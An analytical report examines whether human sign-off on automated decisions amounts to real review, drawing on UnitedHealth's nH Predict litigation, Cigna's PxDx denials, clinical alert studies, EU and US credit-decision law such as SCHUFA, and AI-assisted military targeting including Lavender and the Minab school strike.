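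The lawsuit may still produce much better evidence about how the company used the estimate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's purpose and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules behind the estimates, so the plaintiffs may not be able to test how accurate they were.

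The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. Three days after the order, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Without certification, the plaintiffs can't sue on behalf of all members in the same position.

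STAT's documents are good evidence that the staff target existed, especially since naviHealth explained the target rather than disputing it. They don't show how many patients lost coverage because of it. STAT spoke to only a handful of former employees from a large workforce, and unhappy ones were probably more willing to talk. Measuring the target's effect would require comparing the dates on which coverage ended before and after naviHealth tightened the target from 3% to 1%. If many more stays ended on the estimated date after the change, while patients were no healthier, the company would find it hard to argue that the estimate was only a guide.

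### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

In September 2026, social media posts revived a claim that UnitedHealth denies care with an AI that is wrong 90% of the time. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that the story was nearly three years old. The 90% figure comes from the lawsuit's allegation that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. The Hospitalist reported that, according to the complaint, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

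Suppose patients appeal a share a of denials, and a share r of those appeals succeed. If a share u of the denials that nobody appeals are also wrong, and every appeal is decided correctly, the error rate for all denials is

a·r + (1 − a)·u

An appeal rate of 0.2% on 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. The other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so based on the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

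People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, or may die before they can. An appeal can also succeed because of a document the first reviewer never received, in which case the patient deserved coverage but the reviewer wasn't necessarily careless. Nor does a low appeal rate prove that an insurer's decisions are accurate, because patients may accept a wrong denial if they don't know how to fight it.

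A better method is to have independent clinicians judge a random sample of all denials, which gives an estimate of the error rate for the whole sampled group that a reversal rate cannot. The inspector general of the US health department did this for denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Its 2022 report found that 13% of the denied prior-authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample predates most of the increase at UnitedHealthcare and doesn't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

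### Denials in 1.2 seconds

People disagree about how carefully physicians read the files at naviHealth, but time records give much clearer evidence about Cigna, another large insurer. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx, a program that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the procedure. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor can sign the denial without opening the patient's file. In two months of 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

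Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it checked whether doctors had submitted the right codes for common, low-cost tests and procedures. It also said the check happened after treatment, so it did not keep anyone from getting care. That timing is an important difference from nH Predict, because a patient whose nursing home coverage ends may have to leave before they are ready. But a patient whose claim PxDx rejects may still have to pay the bill.

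An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to exercise medical judgement on claims that require it. When matching the codes is enough to settle a claim, the doctor's signature adds nothing. In both cases a doctor formally made the decision, but the signature is not outcome review. A longer average would be less informative, because a doctor can keep a file open for ten minutes without questioning the recommendation.

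### Alerts that clinicians ignore

In hospitals, the more familiar complaint is that clinicians dismiss software warnings, such as alerts about allergies or dangerous combinations when they prescribe a drug. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 73% of such alerts. The researchers judged about 60% of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians were right to dismiss more than 40% of all alerts and wrong to dismiss nearly 30%.

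An override rate therefore has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it doesn't show whether people dismissed the right alerts. A hospital that tried to reduce the rate to zero would leave patients without drugs they needed. The number of alerts also matters. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that American primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. This resembles the approval fatigue of people who oversee coding agents, although the reminders may also be less relevant to patients whose visits produce more of them.

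Warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show why clinicians need to do more than ignore or obey an alert. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from the hospital records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert for 18% of stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

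A doctor who ignored all of these alerts would have been right 88% of the time but gained nothing from the model. Treating every flagged patient would have meant giving antibiotics to about seven people without sepsis for each one who had it. Relying on the absence of an alert would also have been dangerous, since most sepsis patients never triggered one. In the experiments with radiologists, readers similarly missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. Epic later revised the model, so these figures describe an older version.

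A system called TREWS had better results at five American hospitals. It prompted clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they suspected sepsis. They evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, so they did not accept alerts automatically. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied patients with sepsis and found that, after adjusting for differences between the patients, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

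The researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random. Clinicians may have responded faster when the signs were obvious or the ward was less busy, and either could explain some of the difference. The figures also don't show whether clinicians confirmed the right 38%. But they record what happened after an alert and how the patient fared, which is more useful than knowing only that someone clicked on the alert.

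### Rules that require a clinician's decision

Medicare has told its private insurers that from 2024 they may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but can't end post-acute care because of that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. California passed a similar law, SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary before a health plan can deny it. Any AI the plan uses must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data.

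These rules would stop an insurer from letting software alone issue denials, but UnitedHealth and Cigna both say that physicians already make their denial decisions. A rule about who decides may therefore change little unless regulators also check how those decisions are made. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, goes somewhat further by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. To enforce that, a regulator would need to know how long reviews take, how often physicians reject the recommendation, and what targets physicians and their staff have to meet. The Senate subcommittee's staff wanted stronger rules because even software that can only approve requests may put reviewers under pressure to "rubber-stamp" its recommendations.

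State laws also have limited reach because federal law prevents states from regulating most of what Medicare Advantage plans do, so SB 1120 offers little protection to patients like Millam. Public scrutiny may have had a more direct effect. naviHealth stopped using nH Predict in prior-authorisation reviews and lifted its restrictions on nursing home residents in the same year that STAT published its investigation and the Senate inquiry began. The company said it lifted the restrictions because of an internal review, not because of the scrutiny.

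The government has also begun to use similar technology in traditional Medicare, which has historically required little prior authorisation. In January 2026, it launched WISeR, a six-year trial in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Doctors and hospitals can request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

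The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves by not paying for care it considers inappropriate, adjusted for the quality of their work. That gives them a financial reason to refuse requests, even though a clinician makes the final decision. Savings alone won't show whether the trial is working, because Medicare saves the same amount whether a refusal of a knee operation is right or wrong. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of the refusals, including those nobody appealed, to tell the difference.

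## Credit: court rulings on which step is the decision

UnitedHealth argues that physicians, not software, deny care. Credit companies have made a similar argument, and European judges have ruled on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". If only the last act counts, a bank can let software classify an applicant's income, compute a score and match it to a rule, then have an employee click "approve", and only the click would be the decision. The translator in the loan example would then have no rights under Article 22, because a person formally refused the loan.

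### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA gives its clients a score for the probability that a person will repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

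If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody had to give OQ a detailed explanation of the refusal. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but the lender, which had made a decision, would not normally know.

The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software did that calculation by itself, which met the second condition. The third was met because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

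This ruling moves the decision to an earlier step. Once the score counts as the decision, an employee who later approves the refusal doesn't make it any less automated. The judges warned that if a score were only a "preparatory act", companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 generally prohibits automated decisions but allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The applicant must then at least be able to have a person intervene, give their side and contest the result. That person could then see the translator's whole file, although Article 22 doesn't specify how thoroughly they must read it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption covers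 this kind of scoring.

The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may have read every file and agreed with the score 970 times, or they may have read none. The SCHUFA test can give the same result in both cases, which makes some sense, because a low score has nearly the same consequence for an applicant either way. But a bank could lower its refusal rate by approving a few more low scorers, without reading any files more carefully.

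It is also less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, like the one in the loan example. The Court was concerned about a gap between two companies, but a bank that does everything itself can't claim that another company has the information. The translator might still argue that the refusal as a whole was automated because the employee's approval added nothing. That argument requires evidence about what the employee did, which OQ's case did not require.

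### What the applicant can find out

A second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerned what a company has to explain once a decision counts as automated. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and another court then had to decide what the company must do to comply.

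The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

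Telling the translator that the score would have passed if the same income had arrived in equal monthly payments would help far more than a general description of how credit scores work. It would point to the label "irregular" at step 3, and the translator could then send the bank ten years of tax returns. Such an explanation shows an intermediate step to the one person with a strong reason to object to it. But the translator gets it only after the refusal and only by asking, and the bank can't give it unless it has kept the score's lineage.

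Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of permitted automated decisions. Under that proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. An early compromise draft from the member states dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current text applies until they finish.

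### Which steps escape the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other end, by putting duties on the companies that build and use a system before it has refused anyone. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. However, Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that does not materially influence decisions, because it only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
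- improves the result of work a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- prepares for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or reliability.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would stop a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting the loan pipeline into eight tools and calling each one procedural or preparatory. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the guidelines treat them as one system, even if some would be exempt alone. They apply the same principle to agents that work through linked actions. Requiring a person to be involved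 is not enough to avoid the rules either. This approach comes closer than step approval does to judging the pipeline by its outcome.

The draft distinguishes between handling information and judging it. Software can be exempt if it files visa documents in fixed folders, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". The draft treats references to the relevant law as preparatory, but not a recommendation on a particular case. By this standard, reading the translator's bank statements is procedural, but labelling the income "irregular" for use in a credit score probably isn't.

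One of the draft's examples seems too generous. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official must review the relevant information in the original reports. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, summarising company filings changed many of the judgements that other models based on them. The exemption is therefore safe only if the official reads the originals carefully, and a busy official has an obvious reason to read only the summary.

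The high-risk category for credit does not include AI whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. Under the draft, this exclusion applies even if a lender uses the result in its credit assessment. The bank could therefore buy a separate fraud tool that flags the translator's old address and lowers the score, and the high-risk rules would not cover that tool. If the same check were part of one lending system, the rule on combined components would suggest that it is covered. Coverage also depends on the type of loan, because the draft counts mortgages and ordinary consumer credit as essential services but not travel loans. Software intended only for travel loans would fall outside the category, but software also intended for mortgages or ordinary consumer credit would be high-risk.

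These are the European Commission's interpretations, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding one. The compliance firm Secure Privacy expects final guidelines by the end of the year (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons.

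### A duty to know about automation bias

The omnibus kept Article 14, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which appears with the other amended provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

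Awareness of automation bias may not help much. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse when the advice was wrong, despite their training. The duty to make overriding possible is more promising, but much depends on how hard it is to override. A bank could warn its staff about automation bias and give them a button to reject the score, but require a page of justification each time they use it. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra work.

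Article 14 also doesn't require a person to judge each loan. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 14 has no comparable rule for credit, and it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch for any type of system.

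### Tests in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Since February 2026, British law has allowed most automated decisions as long as the person affected can get information, object and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

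California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The employee at step 7 of the loan pipeline fails the second requirement because they see only a score and a rule. But the rules may give bank customers little protection, since California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

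The British and Californian tests concern what the person did, while the SCHUFA test concerns how much the result depended on the score, so they can give different answers. A loan officer who studies every file and agrees with the score 97% of the time would pass in California, but the lender might still be drawing strongly on the score under EU law. An officer who glances at each file and overrules the score on a hunch in a third of cases might avoid the EU test without having reviewed anything properly.

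Colorado's law has a broader trigger, covering technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about a loan, even if a person makes the final choice. In May 2026 it replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which had not taken effect and now never will, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and relies mainly on disclosure. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a person who receives an unfavourable decision can expect an explanation of the technology's role within 30 days, the chance to correct factual errors in their data, and a meaningful human review on request.

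The right to correct errors would not help the translator, because the deposits really do vary from month to month, but the human review might. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 they must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Some organisations are exempt if they already comply with other rules. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, although another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

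The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an older American law, sets the same requirements whether a person, a program or both made the decision to refuse credit. A lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, at least on request. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, and it isn't enough to write that the applicant's score was too low or that the bank followed an internal policy.

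This rule would force the bank to look at the reasons behind the score, but perhaps not very closely. The official sample form for such notices lists "temporary or irregular employment" and "length of residence" as reasons. The bank could truthfully tick both for the translator without anyone having to ask whether they are good reasons to refuse this applicant.

### The eight loan steps under each test

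The table applies four of these tests to the translator's refusal. The AI Act column treats each step as a separate tool. No court has ruled on such a pipeline, so the entries are estimates.

| Step | A "decision" under SCHUFA? | Outside the AI Act's high-risk rules? | A material influence in Colorado? | An acceptable US reason for refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check identity | No | Yes | No | No, the identity matched |
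| 2. Read documents | No | Probably, as it only extracts data | Unlikely if the figures are right | No |
| 3. Classify income | Possibly | Probably not, as it evaluates finances | Probably | Yes, irregular income |
| 4. Flag possible fraud | Unlikely | Yes, under the fraud exception | Possibly | Yes, if the notice names the address problem |
| 5. Compute a score | Yes, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal | No | Yes | No, a low score is too vague |
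| 6. Match lending rules | Possibly | Perhaps, if a fixed rule isn't AI | Yes | No, an internal policy is too vague |
| 7. Draft a recommendation | Possibly | No, it recommends an outcome | Yes | Only if it gives the reasons behind the score |
| 8. Send the letter | No | Yes | No | No |

The score is the step most likely to count as the decision under SCHUFA, but the translator's problem began two steps earlier. A reviewer who looks only at the score could recalculate it, get the same number and uphold the refusal. The American notice is more likely to identify the label, but it gives the translator no right to have anyone reconsider it. Having both the notice and the right to human intervention would work better than having either alone, because the translator would know what to challenge and someone would have to consider the challenge.

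The table has no column for the British and Californian tests because they concern the person's part in the whole decision. The eight approvals would probably fail both tests, because nobody considered whether to lend.

### Loan officers who can overrule a score

These rules assume that a person with real discretion improves lending, or at least protects applicants. The evidence from working lenders is mixed. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with companies that used an AI-based model to decide how much credit to give their business customers. Only some companies could adjust the model's recommendation. They got better results afterwards, which suggests that they had useful information about their customers that the model lacked.

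*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment at a car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to an automated system or to human underwriters. The automated system's loans earned about 10% more profit each. Its advantage was greater for complicated loans and where the underwriters' incentives conflicted more with the lender's interests.

The two results are compatible because people corrected a model in the first experiment and worked in its place in the second. A supplier may also have dealt with a business customer for years, whereas an underwriter usually knows a car buyer only from the application. The translator's bank is more like the supplier if it has held their account for a decade and someone looks at the account. Neither experiment shows whether human discretion protects applicants from a wrong refusal, because the lenders could observe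 repayment only on credit they had granted.

Loan officers who cannot overrule a score can still influence it through the inputs. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a bank that based its loans on a score alone and rewarded officers for the volume they lent. When an application fell just short, officers tended to re-enter the information with changes until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default. A court that asked only who had the final say at this bank would have missed the judgement officers used when entering the information.

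These studies cover a person working with a single model. When an agent gathers the documents, classifies the income and drafts the refusal, a loan officer has many more automated judgements to accept or reopen. The benefit Costello and colleagues found may not hold if the officer sees only the agent's last recommendation.

### What a ruling can reveal about practice

The SCHUFA judgment is strong evidence of what the law requires but not of how banks behave. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts, so it examined no bank's files and relied on the German court's finding that low scores almost always lead banks to refuse loans. OQ's lender was not a party to the case, and the judgment does not show whether anyone there read her application.

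People who go to court are also a small and unusual group. OQ complained to a regulator in 2018 and got a ruling on the legal question five years later. Most people who want a loan or a phone contract will apply elsewhere long before then.

A bank could measure its dependence on a score much more directly by randomly hiding the score from some loan officers and giving them the rest of the file. Suppose officers who see the score refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants, while those who don't see it refuse 70% of a similar group. Seeing the score would then account for 25 percentage points of the refusals, and the remaining 70 would reflect what officers found in the rest of the file. The test would not show which group made better decisions, but it would give a judge firmer evidence than "almost all cases" for deciding whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

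## Military targeting: investigations of AI-assisted strikes

Most of what the public knows about AI in targeting comes from unnamed officials, leaked findings and organisations that count civilian deaths. Outside researchers can't hide a targeting system's advice from some officers, as a bank could hide a score from some of its loan officers. The people on a target list can't ask for an explanation or appeal the decision.

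### From data to a strike

A strike comes at the end of a chain of steps. Analysts collect images and other intelligence, and label a building or a person as a military target. Someone adds the target to a list, others verify that the information is still correct, and a commander approves the strike. Baptist News Global lists the military's own steps in this "kill chain" as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

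The military may have only minutes to decide whether to strike a moving target, but planners choose fixed sites long in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the United States handles fixed sites in the Middle East. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations there, keeps a target list that the military has compiled over decades and that its lawyers examine. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

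Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main American software for this work. It combines satellite images, radar and other data, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to search and summarise documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every regional American command uses it.

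This chain has the same weakness as the loan pipeline. A commander sees "military facility" next to a set of coordinates, much as the employee sees a low score, but the evidence for the label is several steps earlier.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, all of whom had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets during the war, according to Common Dreams. Nover reports in *Israel’s lethal AI* that Lavender marked 37,000 people.

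According to claims quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly allowed this even though it knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

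If that rate held for everyone on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A check of the target's sex can find an error only if the person is a woman. If Lavender had wrongly marked a man, the check would miss the error, however attentive the officer was and even if the check took an hour. The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey had even less time, but they looked at the aircraft they were asked to identify.

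Lavender's output also fed a second system, Where's Daddy?, which The Conversation describes as following the people Lavender had marked and alerting the military when they returned home, often to their families. Even if this system worked perfectly, it could lead to the home of a man who was not a militant. The one-in-ten chance of a mistake would no longer be visible by then, as happens when later steps treat probabilities as facts.

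The Israeli military disputes the officers' account of human involvement, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to Nover, the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Its statement and the officers' account could both be literally true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made a decision. The two sides disagree about whether that decision involved any judgement of the evidence.

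Outsiders can't settle this dispute because they can't check what the six officers did or whether other units worked the same way. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own habits, which is much weaker evidence than Cigna's records of how long its doctors spent on denials. Officers who regret a strike may also want to blame the machine or their superiors, but the officer who gave the estimate was admitting to careless work, which people seldom invent. The Guardian's reporting isn't independent confirmation, because +972 shared the accounts with it (Fortune, 2024). The military could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how long officers kept each file open and how many names they rejected.

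### A school with an old military label

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported deaths range from 156 to about 175, and most of the dead were children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. In March, Defense One (2026) reported 175 dead. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime.

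The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the first mistake was that American records still listed it as a military site. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the correction never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

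That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Outdated information was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

A record of the label's lineage would have helped only partly. It would have shown a reviewer which images the label came from and how old they were, about seven years according to the New York Times. But the label wasn't based on the analyst's correction, so the record would not have led anyone to it. Finding the correction required searching elsewhere for evidence against the label.

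Several later checks could have caught the error. According to The New York Times (2026), officers are supposed to verify old target data with newer imagery. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

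Albergotti describes another safeguard, which lets reviewers request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if they notice something odd in the final days before a strike. Because it depends on a reviewer's suspicion, it offers little protection against a label that looks ordinary. At Minab, a comparison could have revealed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to request one.

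The military had also cut the staff who looked for civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a 2022 strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. CENTCOM's own team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

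### Human error and reliance on Maven

The first detailed reports attributed the strike to human error. On 11 March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list had probably caused it. A week later, Albergotti's sources said that human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

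In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays its main findings. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike.

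Erfan (2026) summarizes the same investigation in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, staff were relying on a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

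In Skitka's terms, this would be an error of omission. Jovchevski and colleagues might not call it automation bias, because they exclude errors made under unreasonable workloads. Evidence against the target's label was available, including the 2019 note and the business listings, but the exclusion may cover planners who had minutes for work that once took hours. If so, more of the responsibility would fall on whoever set the schedule.

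The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the old label and failed to correct it, which explains how the school got into the database. Reliance on Maven may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end. If Maven took the label from the official records, its recommendation added no new evidence, but a busy planner could still have taken it for independent confirmation.

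Neither account shows that the school would have survived without AI. Records had listed it as a military site for years, so planners working by hand could have chosen it too. O'Connor recalls a similar mistake made with little or no AI in 1988, when an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The stronger claim against Maven is that a database with the same share of old labels would produce more mistakes in a day, because Maven let the United States plan far more strikes at once.

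Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence connects it to the choice of the school. Amnesty International USA says Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran.

### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

An American general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. Egypt Independent reports that CENTCOM has held it since then. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

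The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, how long they considered it, or what they saw on the screen. For example, knowing whether Maven displayed the age of the satellite images would show whether a reviewer ignored a warning sign or was never shown it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably right, since nobody has reported otherwise, but the details of the review are still unknown.

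Bloomberg's sources took part in the review, so they had better access than most, but they may have had reasons to stress some failures over others. Blaming software and staff cuts, for instance, draws attention away from the officers who approved the target. The unconnected tool and the outdated label are the best-supported parts of the story, because separate newsrooms reported them and nobody involved has publicly denied them. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven depends on one news organisation's unnamed sources, although it is consistent with experiments on how people respond to automated advice.

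### Minutes per target

CENTCOM says it struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to Vision of Humanity. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target.

Suppose r reviewers each work h hours on T targets, and k people must look at each target. The average time for each look, in minutes, is

60rh / (kT)

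For the opening day, T is 1,000. Suppose the final review takes place over the 48 hours before the strikes and each reviewer spends 12 hours a day on it, so h is 24.

| Reviewers | One person looks at each target | Two people look at each target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes |

The first two rows correspond to CENTCOM's civilian-harm team after and before the cuts. A reviewer could look up a site on a public map and compare an old satellite image with a new one in 14 minutes, but probably couldn't do both in 1.4 minutes. At the 20 seconds per name reported for Lavender, one person could review all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

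The third row gives the size of a crew that, according to Baptist News Global, used Maven to match the output of 2,000 people who worked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The same article reports that military leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour. At that rate, a crew of 20 would have 1.2 minutes of one person's time for each decision, to cover review and all other work.

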